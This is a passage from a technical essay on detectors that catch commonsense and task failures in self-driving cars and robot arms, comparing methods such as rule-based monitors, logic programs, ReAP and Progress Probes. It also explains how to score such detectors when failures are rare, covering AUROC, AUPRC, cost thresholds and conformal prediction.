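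A driver with common sense would avoid an object that looks like a vehicle one moment and a bicycle the next, whatever it is. In the real crash, the car's sensors registered the pedestrian about six seconds before impact, but the software did not determine that it needed emergency braking until 1.3 seconds before impact.

The simulation is weak evidence that the synthesizer would have done better on the road. The simulator could not show a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin edited the lidar data by hand to reflect the bicycle's length. She also took the vision labels from the accident report and ran the analysis after the simulation had finished. The result shows that the rules give a sensible answer when they start from the right facts, but not how often they would raise the same alarm about something harmless. The definition of a threat also leaves out anything that isn't moving,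 such as a lorry stopped in the lane.

A larger test used nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore with hand-checked labels. Gilpin gave about half the objects in each frame a wrong label or size and checked whether the monitors could find the errors. The figures are averages over ten runs on 18,538 labelled objects.

| | Correct | "False positives" | "False negatives" |
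|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer (report every monitor's errors) | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one part | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Each row adds up to 100 percent, so the last two columns are shares of all cases rather than error rates, and the 4.8 percent is easy to mistake for the false alarm rate. Since about half the objects had errors, the actual false alarm and miss rates are about twice as high. With the safety priority, the false alarm rate was around 9.6 percent and the monitors missed around 3.4 percent of the errors, for a recall of about 96.6 percent. Without the synthesizer, the false alarm rate was around 14 percent and recall was around 85 percent.

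The synthesizer therefore reduced both kinds of mistake. In one example, a pedestrian was labelled "traffic cone", and the monitor flagged the label because the object was too tall for a cone. Most people would also reject that label, so this counts as a commonsense failure of judgement. But real vision software more often confuses similar objects, such as a van and a small truck, and a size check is much less useful for catching those errors.

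### Inferring errors from other drivers

A driver who thinks the light is green but sees a stream of cars crossing ahead will conclude that it is probably red. Researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas have written this kind of inference as logic programs, which draw conclusions from lists of facts and rules.

Everyday rules usually have exceptions, and the programs have to allow for them. The standard example is that birds normally fly but penguins don't. Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021), in *AUTO-DISCERN*, collected 35 driving rules of this form, such as changing lanes to pass a slow vehicle unless the other lanes are blocked, and their program used them to choose a car's actions. They wrote that its decisions would always be correct if the rules and the description of the scene were correct, but this doesn't cover cases where the description is wrong.

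Later programs look for errors in the description itself. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, reported first results, and Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, extended them. Their system runs in the CARLA driving simulator and has these steps:

1. Neural networks use images from six cameras to map the vehicles and the road around the car. A separate network classifies the car's own traffic light as red or not red.
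2. Another network classifies what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as turning left or changing lanes.
3. If at least two vehicles start doing the same thing in nearly the same place within 20 seconds, the system records a collective behaviour.
4. The logic program looks for an explanation. Traffic crossing the junction means that the car's own light is red. Several cars leaving a lane at the same spot, with no junction nearby, mean that something is blocking the lane.
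5. If the networks have reported a green light or a clear lane, the program flags the contradiction and overrides them.

A missed red light is normally a sensing error. But if there is crossing traffic, a person reading the car's own list of objects and their movements could tell that "green" must be wrong, which makes the car's conclusion a commonsense failure under the test that uses such a list. The logic program can detect this kind of error, but it can't detect a missed red light at an empty junction.

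The program improved the detection of red lights in all eight of the first set of recordings. The table shows four of them.

| Recording | Accuracy without logic | Accuracy with logic | Recall without logic | Recall with logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 47.9% | 95.5% | 14.5% | 99.4% |
| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 76.3% | 83.9% | 40.9% | 72.7% |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 25.7% | 81.3% | 10.1% | 84.1% |
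| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 35.2% | 40.6% | 7.7% | 20.5% |

The 95.5 percent in the first row comes from Kimbrell's earlier paper. The 2026 paper gives 85.5 percent, but both papers report the same precision and recall, to within rounding, and those values are consistent only with 95.5 percent.

These gains are large partly because the light detector was so bad. It ran in rain and other weather that was missing from its training data, and in Town 3 it found only one red light in ten. With a good detector, the logic would have fewer errors to fix.

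The gains also depend on how often the logic applies. It needs a nearby junction and at least one collective behaviour, so it would almost never apply on a quiet road at night. The researchers also exclude the first few frames after a light turns from red to green. Neither paper gives the share of frames that meet these conditions, but the 2025 results imply that it was between 7.5 and 84 percent for the recording in Town 1 with 200 vehicles. The logic raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, so it must have covered at least that share of frames. It was right in every frame it covered, so the 16 percent of frames that the combined system got wrong must have been ones it didn't cover.

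In the tests with a stopped vehicle blocking the lane, the networks alone detected the obstruction in 23 to 93 percent of frames, depending on the recording, and the combined system detected it in all of them. But every frame contained an obstruction, so a program that always reported one would also have scored 100 percent. The other cars also always changed lanes to avoid the obstruction, so the tests don't measure how often the logic would report an obstacle on a clear road, for instance when two cars move over for an exit.

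Kimbrell and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation because it runs the logic only when a network's estimate of its uncertainty is high. They put animals on the road that were not in the networks' training data. The networks alone detected none of them. With the logic, the system detected 29 percent in one town and 33 percent in another, with no false alarms. The researchers attribute the misses to the uncertainty estimate, which did not always rise when an animal was in front of the car. In those cases, the logic did not run.

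This version applies common sense only when the input is unfamiliar. That saves computing, but mistakes that the network makes with confidence go unchecked. A familiar sight, such as a school bus, would be unlikely to trigger the check.

Other drivers can be wrong as well. On 12 January 2026, four vehicles passed a stopped school bus in Austin while a Waymo waited. A rule that infers a signal's state from other drivers' behavior would have indicated that the bus had no active signals, the same wrong answer the Waymo got from the person in Michigan. But the same kind of rule would have helped the Waymo that stopped at a puddle other cars were crossing.

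### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Engineers can show it what a camera sees and ask whether anything looks wrong. They don't have to write a rule for each situation, because the model has learned many everyday facts from its training data, probably including those needed for the hamburger example.

A model may have learned a fact and still fail to apply it to a scene. When researchers asked GPT-4o about trucks carrying traffic lights, it flagged one for the wrong reason and classified another as normal. Newer models may well do better, but an engineer would need to test them on the kind of scene the car will encounter.

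The evidence on robot arms is more systematic, because a laboratory can run an arm hundreds of times and record which attempts fail. The network that chooses the arm's movements is called a policy. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models trained further on robot movements.

Sentinel, from 2024, was an influential early detector for such policies. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes the two signals it combined. The first, STAC, measures how much the actions disagree when the policy generates several for the same situation. The second is a vision-language model's judgment of whether the robot is making progress. The two complement each other, since a confidently wrong policy may produce very consistent actions, and then only the second signal can reveal the problem.

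Later researchers have mostly tested STAC by itself, and it has done badly. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.477 for STAC in simulated tests. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. These tests left out Sentinel's vision-language model, so the result doesn't count against Sentinel as a whole.

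Bhardwaj and colleagues tested another vision-language model, Robometer, which other researchers had trained on videos of robots to estimate how far a task has progressed. Its AUROC was 0.779 without further training and 0.922 after training on successful and failed runs of the same tasks. General knowledge therefore helped somewhat, but examples of the particular robot's failures improved detection a lot.

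### Learning from a robot's own runs

ReAP and Progress Probes, both from October 2026, are small detectors for one robot policy at a time. ReAP has two parts. The first uses the current camera images to estimate the risk that the run will fail. The second also uses the policy's next few proposed movements to predict what the scene will look like to the detector after them, then estimates the risk again. If either estimate crosses its threshold, ReAP raises an alarm. The researchers set the thresholds on successful runs held out of the training data.

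ReAP learns from both successful and failed runs, and people only have to record how each run ended. Every moment of a successful run gets a target risk of 0. In a failed run of *T* steps, counted from 0, the target at step *t* is:

risk = *t* ÷ (*T* − 1)

The target risk is 0.5 halfway through a failed run and 1 at the end. This saves a lot of labelling, but it misrepresents many failures. A robot that carries a cup perfectly for 50 steps and then drops it did nothing risky at step 25, yet that step has a target of about 0.5 in the training data.

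The second part matters for commonsense failures because one action can be right and another wrong in the same scene. To check that ReAP uses the proposed movements, Liu and colleagues replaced them with movements from a different run of the same task. The second part's balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so guessing scores 0.5.

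The table compares ReAP with two other detectors on four simulated robot policies. LogpZO looks for departures from successful runs, so it mainly detects unfamiliarity. Like ReAP, SAFE-MLP learns from both successes and failures, but it takes the policy's activations as input instead of camera images. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output.

| Robot policy | ReAP | LogpZO | SAFE-MLP |
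|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.770 | 0.531 | 0.687 |
| π₀ | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.869 |
| π₀.₅ | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.668 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.779 | 0.561 | 0.559 |

ReAP is the most consistent of the three. Another detector, FIPER, which combines uncertainty about actions with unfamiliarity, had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP for the first three policies but raised alarms later. On a real robot arm, ReAP scored 0.713 for folding cloth, 0.900 for stacking plates and 0.800 for picking up cubes.

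Progress Probes need no failed runs at all. They estimate from the policy's activations how much of the task remains, using a linear formula, which is about the simplest model possible. The training data consists of successful runs, and the correct answer at step *t* of a run with *T* steps is 1 − *t*/*T*. During operation, the detector compares this estimate with a timetable based on *μ*, the average length of a successful run:

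score = estimated share remaining − (1 − *t*/*μ*)

Suppose successful runs take 100 steps on average. At step 60, 40 percent of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 70 percent remains, the score is 0.3. The detector raises an alarm if the score is above its threshold.

A robot that works slowly but well also gets a high score. At step 130 the timetable has reached −0.3, so a run with only 10 percent of the task left scores 0.4, higher than the robot that was stuck at step 60.

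In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful runs and tested it on 600 others, half of them failures. The AUROC was 0.909, and it hardly fell, to 0.900, on tasks that were missing from the probe's training data. With the threshold set for a 5 percent false alarm rate, the detectors caught these shares of the failures by the end of the run:

| Detector | Trained on failed runs of these tasks | Failures caught |
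|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | No | 64% |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 77% |
| Robometer, as it came | No | 33% |
| Robometer, after further training | Yes | 72% |

Failed runs are clearly useful, but the probe does well without them. It also needs far less compute to run than Robometer, which has 4 billion parameters and takes about half a second per judgement. The probe takes a few hundredths of a millisecond because the policy has already computed the activations.

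The results on a real robot arm are harder to interpret. The paper reports that the probe has the highest average AUROC over six tasks, at 0.78, compared with 0.69 for LogpZO. But the scores it lists for the separate tasks average 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for LogpZO, which would put LogpZO ahead. The researchers may have pooled the moments from all six tasks before calculating the AUROC. With only 20 runs per task, neither ranking is reliable.

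### Common sense, unfamiliar input and task failure

These robot detectors learn what success or failure looks like, which is not the same as common sense. Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to heat some soup, and it puts a metal bowl in the microwave. It grips the bowl well, spills nothing and finishes on time. A Progress Probe would show the robot on schedule. LogpZO would raise an alarm only if the bowl or the movement looked unusual. ReAP could catch the mistake only if people had recorded it as a failure in earlier runs. Unless someone had given it a rule about metal and microwaves, the reasonableness monitor would accept the description, because a robot can move a bowl. A vision-language model has the best chance of catching the mistake, because its training text includes many warnings against putting metal in microwaves.

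A robot can also fail at a task without lacking common sense. For example, it may drop a glass because its gripper is wet. ReAP might well predict this failure, but an evaluator who counts the alarm as a success for commonsense detection is measuring how well ReAP predicts task failures in general.

The distinction also applies to driving. The San Antonio taxi made steady progress towards its destination until it reached the creek, so a progress detector would have had little to flag. The Waymo that stopped at a puddle fell behind schedule, so a progress detector could have caught it.

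Unfamiliarity predicts failure in some systems but not in others. LogpZO did about as well as ReAP for π₀ and π₀.₅, but scored close to chance for OpenVLA and Fast-WAM. An engineer can't tell in advance whether unfamiliarity will predict failure in a new car or robot.

### Shared blind spots

A detector adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it watches. The risk is greatest when both are built the same way. π₀.₅, for example, started as a vision-language model called PaliGemma. If engineers used PaliGemma to judge a robot running π₀.₅, anything missing from PaliGemma's original training data could be missing from both models.

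Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of errors that testers insert at random. The system then makes 1,000 errors of its own, 400 of them in a kind of scene that neither the system nor the detector has learned about. If the detector catches none of those 400 and 90 percent of the other 600, it catches 540 errors, or 54 percent. The first test didn't reveal this weakness because random errors don't cluster where the system is weak, and Gilpin's 93.5 percent figure has the same limitation.

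The robot results come from failures that the policies really had, so any blind spots a detector shares with the policy have already lowered its score. But the papers don't separate failures that are hard for any detector from those a detector misses because it resembles the policy.

The closest to a direct comparison is between detectors that read the policy's activations and detectors that process images of the scene independently. ReAP's first part uses its own image-processing network and has no access to the policy. Used alone, it had higher balanced accuracy than SAFE-MLP for three of the four policies and lower for π₀. In tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, detectors that read activations generally did best. These results don't settle whether independence helps, because the detectors also differ in other aspects of their design and in training.

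When the real arm poured coffee beans into a bowl, the Progress Probe had an AUROC of only 0.26, which means it usually gave failed moments lower scores than successful ones. LogpZO, which read the same policy's activations in these tests, scored 0.74 on the task, which suggests that the activations held some sign of the failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up so little of the image that the activations barely change, but in that case no detector that reads them could detect the spill. The probe may instead have failed because it tracks progress, and a robot can spill beans without falling behind schedule.

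Kimbrell and colleagues' logic program has the same problem as the language models. It has no training data of its own, but it gets nearly all its facts from the car's neural networks, ignoring only their output for the traffic light. Rain that hides the light can also hide the crossing traffic, which leaves the program with no facts that contradict the networks' error.

The synthesizer is better placed here because lidar and cameras fail in different conditions. Glare that blinds a camera has little effect on lidar, which can still detect a large object the camera misses. A second sensor offers less protection against a commonsense failure like the one in San Antonio, where the car needed a second judgement about whether to drive on.

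## Scoring a detector when failures are rare

Half of the simulated runs used to test the Progress Probe were failures, but a car on the road may drive for hundreds of hours between commonsense failures. When failures are that rare, a detector with impressive test results can raise a thousand false alarms for every failure it catches.

Suppose a company records 1,000,000 ten-second windows of driving, about 2,778 hours, and 10 of them contain a real failure. The base rate, the share of windows with a failure, is 1 in 100,000. The numbers are invented, but failures this rare still matter to a large fleet. At this base rate, 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day would have about 36 failures a day in total. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition in which "rare" is relative and covers situations that occur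 often enough across a full fleet to be a problem.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of windows that a detector judges correctly. A detector that never raises an alarm gets the 10 failures wrong and the other 999,990 windows right, so it is 99.999 percent accurate.

Now take a detector with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false alarm rate. Its accuracy is only 99 percent, lower than that of the silent detector. On average, it produces these results:

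- It catches 9.5 of the 10 failures.
- It raises about 10,000 false alarms (1 percent of 999,990), or 3.6 per hour of driving.
- Its precision is 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 10,000), or about 0.1 percent.

If *π* is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

precision = *πR* ÷ (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 9.5 false alarms in 999,990 windows. Its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000, with no loss of recall.

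Accuracy is unsuitable here because it treats a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

Several of the robot studies report balanced accuracy, which avoids this problem by giving the silent detector 50 percent and the other one 97 percent. But because ordinary windows outnumber failures by 99,999 to 1, it implicitly counts each miss as heavily as 99,999 false alarms, whether or not anyone thinks a miss is that bad. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make this objection to the Youden index, which is balanced accuracy on a different scale, in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

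### Curves for every threshold

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. Researchers often want to compare detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, so they draw curves that cover every possible threshold.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the area under this curve, the AUROC, to compare robot detectors. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate.

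The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under it, the AUPRC, is roughly the average precision as recall rises from zero to 100 percent. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the base rate, which is 0.00001 in the million windows. An AUPRC of 0.01, though low, would be a thousand times what guessing gives.

### Two detectors and five measures

Suppose engineers run detectors A and B on the million windows and gradually lower each threshold until the detector has caught all ten failures. They note how many false alarms it has raised by the first catch, the second and so on:

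- Detector A: 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 8,000, 10,000
- Detector B: 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200,000, 400,000

Detector B finds eight of the ten failures with very few false alarms but hardly detects the other two. Detector A finds all ten, but finding any of them means accepting many false alarms. The table gives each detector's expected loss, in units of one false alarm, at the threshold that minimizes that loss.

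| Measure | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often does a failure score higher than an ordinary window? | 0.996 | 0.940 |
| AUPRC | What is the average precision across all levels of recall? | 0.002 | 0.337 |
| False alarm rate at 95% recall | How many ordinary windows set off the detector if it has to catch nearly every failure? | 1% | 40% |
| Recall at 0.1 alarms per hour | What share of failures can it catch if people can answer only one alarm per ten hours of driving? | 10% | 80% |
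| Expected cost if a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms | How much do all its mistakes cost? | 10,000 | 20,100 |
| Expected cost if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms | The same | 8,000 | 2,100 |

Each detector wins on three rows. A researcher who reports only one measure has therefore made a choice about what matters, perhaps without noticing.

With only ten failures, 95 percent recall means catching all of them, so the false alarm rate at that recall depends entirely on the failure that is hardest to detect. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixing a minimum recall in this way. They write that a demand to find at least 90 percent of cancers sounds reasonable but can require very different thresholds depending on the base rate and the false alarm rate. For detector B, such a minimum would mean accepting 399,900 extra false alarms to catch two more failures.

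Recall at a fixed number of alarms per hour suits a company whose staff can answer only a limited number. The detectors' ranking can change with the limit. At four alarms an hour, detector A catches all ten failures and detector B still catches eight.

One can also limit the share of alarms that are false and then maximise recall, as *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) does. The paper rejects the AUROC for its purpose because even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. If at most half the alarms may be false, detector B catches three failures and detector A catches none, since detector A's precision never gets near 50 percent. But detector A is the better choice if a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

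### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many researchers believe that precision-recall curves are better than ROC curves whenever failures are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for this in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes, and tested it on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases. At one threshold, it found 500 of the positives and raised 160 false alarms, for a precision of about 75 percent. With ten times as many negatives, the same threshold gave 1,600 false alarms and precision fell to about 25 percent, but the ROC curve did not change.

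They also tested five programs that search for a type of gene, using worm data in which 111 of the 13,555 candidates were real. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of only 0.054. Another program had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, but an AUROC of 0.772. A biologist would therefore choose a different program depending on which measure they used.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve doesn't change with the base rate because the classifier doesn't change. In one of their simulations, a single point on the ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. At the base rate of the million windows, its precision would be about 0.0006. Anyone who knows the base rate can calculate these figures from the ROC curve, but a reader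 who isn't told it can easily overlook the poor performance.

This mostly settles the argument about curves, since each can be converted into the other. The argument about areas is harder to settle, because an area reduces the whole curve to one number and has to weight some parts more than others.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out those weights. For a threshold *t*, let *F*(*t*) be the false alarm rate and *A*(*t*) the share of all windows that score above *t*. Then:

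AUROC = 1 − average of *F*(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *π*) × average of [*F*(*t*) ÷ *A*(*t*)]

Both averages set *t* to the score of each real failure in turn. Dividing by *A*(*t*) gives far more weight to mistakes among the highest scores, where *A*(*t*) is tiny.

For example, suppose the highest-scoring window in the million is ordinary and the second-highest is a failure. Swapping them raises the average precision, the usual estimate of the AUPRC, by 0.05. If the tenth failure ranks 100,000th, swapping it with an ordinary window just above it raises the average precision by about one ten-billionth. Each swap raises the AUROC by the same amount, one ten-millionth.

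McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the AUROC and the AUPRC should depend on how people will use the classifier rather than on how rare the positives are. They recommend the AUROC when nobody knows the use yet, and also when misses are very serious, because the failures a detector is likely to miss have low scores. They recommend the AUPRC when false alarms are the more serious mistake, such as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs.

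They also warn that, under certain conditions, if failures are much rarer in one group than in another, the correction that raises the AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the group where failures are common. A company that tuned its detector by AUPRC could improve it for a city that floods every month and neglect a city that floods every few years. The evidence for this effect in real data was mixed when the groups had similar base rates of failure.

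The belief that the AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare seems to have spread partly by repetition. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and 135 cited only papers that didn't make the claim.

Later work has not ended the disagreement. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) found that methods for predicting connections in networks often ranked differently under the two areas under the curve when real connections were rare. It recommends the AUPRC, but the difference doesn't show which ranking is right. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the usual advice that precision-recall curves are often more informative for rare classes.

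The AUPRC also depends on the software used to calculate it. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* compared ten popular programs and found that they ranked classifiers differently and that some gave scores that were too high.

The AUPRC does have one advantage. When Richardson and colleagues added negatives that were very easy to classify, the AUROC rose and the AUPRC did not change. A company could get the same effect by adding a million windows of cars parked in a depot. If those windows never score above a real failure, detector A's AUROC rises from 0.996 to 0.998, and its false alarm rate at 95 percent recall halves to 0.5 percent. The number of alarms per hour also halves because there are now twice as many hours, but the staff would still have to answer the same alarms.

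The AUROC also rises with improvements that are too small to be useful. Suppose detector B is improved so that it catches the last two failures after 20,000 and 40,000 false alarms instead of 200,000 and 400,000. Its AUROC rises from 0.940 to 0.994. But if a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, catching the ninth failure isn't worth 19,900 more false alarms, so the best threshold and the expected cost stay the same.

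Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUROC as a measure of how well scores separate two groups, but they say that no AUROC is high enough to establish that a model is useful. That seems right for rare failures. Either area can help researchers compare early designs, but deciding whether to install a detector requires weighing the consequences of its mistakes.

### When an alarm is worth raising

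Let *p* be the probability that the current window contains a failure, given everything the detector has observed. Let *c*_FA be the loss from a false alarm and *c*_miss the loss from a missed failure.

If the detector raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*_FA, because the alarm is a mistake only if there is no failure. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × *c*_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when:

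(1 − *p*) × *c*_FA < *p* × *c*_miss

Solving for *p* gives the rule:

raise an alarm if *p* > *c*_FA ÷ (*c*_FA + *c*_miss)

Doctors use the same reasoning. For women with an ovarian tumour, a common threshold for more extensive surgery is a 10 percent probability of cancer, according to Van Calster and colleagues. Doctors who use this threshold accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, which implies that the benefit of operating on a cancer is nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation.

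If missing a failure is 10,000 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 in 10,001. How strong the evidence has to be depends on the base rate. Before the detector considers any evidence, the odds of a failure are 1 to 99,999. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is in a failure than in ordinary driving:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

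Raising the chance of a failure from 1 in 99,999 to 1 in 10,000 requires a likelihood ratio of about 10. So the detector should raise an alarm when the evidence favours a failure by about 10 to 1, even though an alarm on evidence that weak will almost always be false.

The rule also shows why low precision doesn't make a detector useless. The total cost of a detector's mistakes is:

total cost = false alarms × *c*_FA + missed failures × *c*_miss

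The table applies this to the million windows, again with a miss as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

| Detector | False alarms | Failures missed | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 10 | None | 100,000 |
| 95% recall, 1% false alarm rate | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 15,000 |
| 60% recall, 50% precision | 6 | 4 | 50% | 40,006 |

The detector with a precision of 0.1 percent is the best of the three under these weights for misses and false alarms. It raises about 1,050 false alarms for each failure it catches, so it is better than no detector only if a miss is more than about 1,050 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the company would do better to switch the detector off.

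Engineers rarely know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but they can check whether their choice of detector changes across a plausible range of ratios. Van Calster and colleagues describe doctors who accepted thresholds from 5 to 40 percent. Of the two detectors compared earlier, A is better if a miss is more than about 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and B is better below that. A company that puts the ratio between 10,000 and 100,000 can therefore choose A without settling on a figure.

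The rule requires the scores to be accurate probabilities. If a detector divided every probability by 100, its AUROC would stay the same because the order of the windows would not change. But with the threshold at 1 in 10,001, it would raise no alarm until the true probability reached about 1 percent. Engineers have to check that, of the windows scored at 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 10,000 are failures.

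The rule also assumes that each decision can be made separately and that losses add up. This doesn't hold if ten alarms arrive at once and only one person can answer them. Flores and colleagues recommend measures such as recall among the *K* highest scores when only a fixed number of alarms can be answered. The loss assigned to a miss should also include only harm that an alarm would have prevented, which depends on how early the alarm comes and what the fallback does.

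### Counting windows and counting events

A failure can last longer than one ten-second window. Suppose the ten failed windows belong to five events. In one, a car sits at a harmless puddle for a minute and fills six windows. The other four events fill one window each.

| What the detector catches | Recall by window | Recall by event |
|---|---|---|
| Only the car at the puddle | 60% | 20% |
| Only the four brief failures | 40% | 80% |

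Counting by window gives more weight to long failures, but these are not necessarily the dangerous ones. A car that stalls at a puddle may block a lane for minutes, while a car can drive into a creek in seconds. Counting by event usually reflects what people care about more closely.

Counting events instead of windows also lowers the number of false alarms. A plastic bag caught on a sensor may set off a detector in many windows in a row, but staff respond only once. If the 10,000 false alarms come in runs of five windows, staff receive 2,000 alarms, or 0.72 an hour instead of 3.6.

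The rules for grouping windows into failures can also inflate a detector's score. If one alarm anywhere in a failure counts as a catch, a detector that raises alarms at random in 1 percent of windows has a 63 percent chance of catching a failure that lasts 100 windows, about 17 minutes. Evaluators can require the alarm to come within a set time after the failure begins. They can also report how many failures random alarms at the same rate would have caught.

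Robot researchers usually count detections and false alarms by run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) counts a run as flagged if its score crosses the threshold at any point. The paper also reports how early the alarms came, and warns that a detector can score well on speed by flagging every run immediately.

A detector's false alarm rate is much higher per run than per window, because each run offers many chances for a false alarm. A 20-minute taxi trip contains 120 windows. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent per window, about 70 percent of trips would have at least one false alarm if the windows were independent. To keep that share at 5 percent, the rate per window would have to be about 1 in 2,300. Readers therefore need to know which unit each study used before they compare false alarm rates.

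### Precision somewhere else

A detector's precision depends on how common failures are where it is used. The table applies the formula at different base rates to a single detector with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false alarm rate.

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

The top row resembles many laboratory tests. In simulation, where half the runs were failures, the Progress Probe's 64 percent recall and 5 percent false alarm rate give a precision of 93 percent. With the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would be 1.3 percent on a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs.

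A detector for just one failure mode has an even harder task. Waymo received roughly one school bus citation per 60,000 hours of driving, or one per 21.6 million windows. If failures were as rare as these citations, a detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate would raise more than 200,000 false alarms for each failure it caught.

Recall and the false alarm rate carry over to a new city better than precision does, but only if failures and ordinary driving look much the same in both cities. A detector tuned in Phoenix might raise more false alarms in Houston because wet roads are more common there. It might also have lower recall if floods in Houston look different from the few that Phoenix had. An engineer who moves a detector to a new city should therefore measure the false alarm rate again there and recalculate precision with the local base rate.

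### Thresholds set by conformal prediction

The cost rule needs accurate probabilities, which are hard to estimate from few failures. Many robot researchers instead use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from successful runs alone, without assuming how the scores are distributed.

In its simplest form for robots, it works like this:

1. Engineers collect *n* successful runs that they did not use to train the detector.
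2. They record the highest score the detector gave at any moment of each run.
3. They choose *α*, the share of successful runs in which they will tolerate a false alarm.
4. They sort the *n* highest scores from low to high, and take the one in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 99 runs and an *α* of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If a new successful run is comparable to the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the probability that the run triggers any false alarm is at most 5 percent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives this kind of guarantee for STAC, the detector that measures how inconsistent a robot's proposed actions are.

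Some detectors use a threshold that changes during the run, because scores are often lowest at the start. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) does this for FIPER's two scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertain actions. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds. This can't happen more often than either score exceeds its own threshold, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

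The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs and an *α* of 10 percent, the correct threshold is the 19th score. Without the "+ 1", the threshold would be the 18th score, and the false alarm probability could be as high as 3 in 21, or 14 percent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the "+ 1" and so calls its false alarm level approximate.

Even with the correction, 5 percent is the average rate across all the sets of runs engineers might have collected. For a particular set of 99 runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 10 percent.

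The guarantee also covers only runs comparable to those used to set the threshold. Römer and colleagues require the calibration runs to be independent and drawn from the same distribution as later runs. A new kitchen or a snowy road would violate this assumption, and the guarantee provides no way to detect the violation.

The 5 percent guarantee on false alarms also doesn't ensure any level of recall. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) sets its thresholds from successful runs, and those runs can't show how a failure will score. A detector that scored runs at random would meet the guarantee and catch about 5 percent of failures.

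Precision can also remain poor. The million windows make up about 8,333 taxi trips of 20 minutes each. A 5 percent false alarm rate per trip would produce about 416 false alarms. Even if the ten failures happened on different trips and the detector caught them all, only about 2 percent of flagged trips would contain a failure. Raising that share to half would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 832 trips, and conformal prediction can't guarantee a rate that low without at least 832 failure-free trips to calibrate on.

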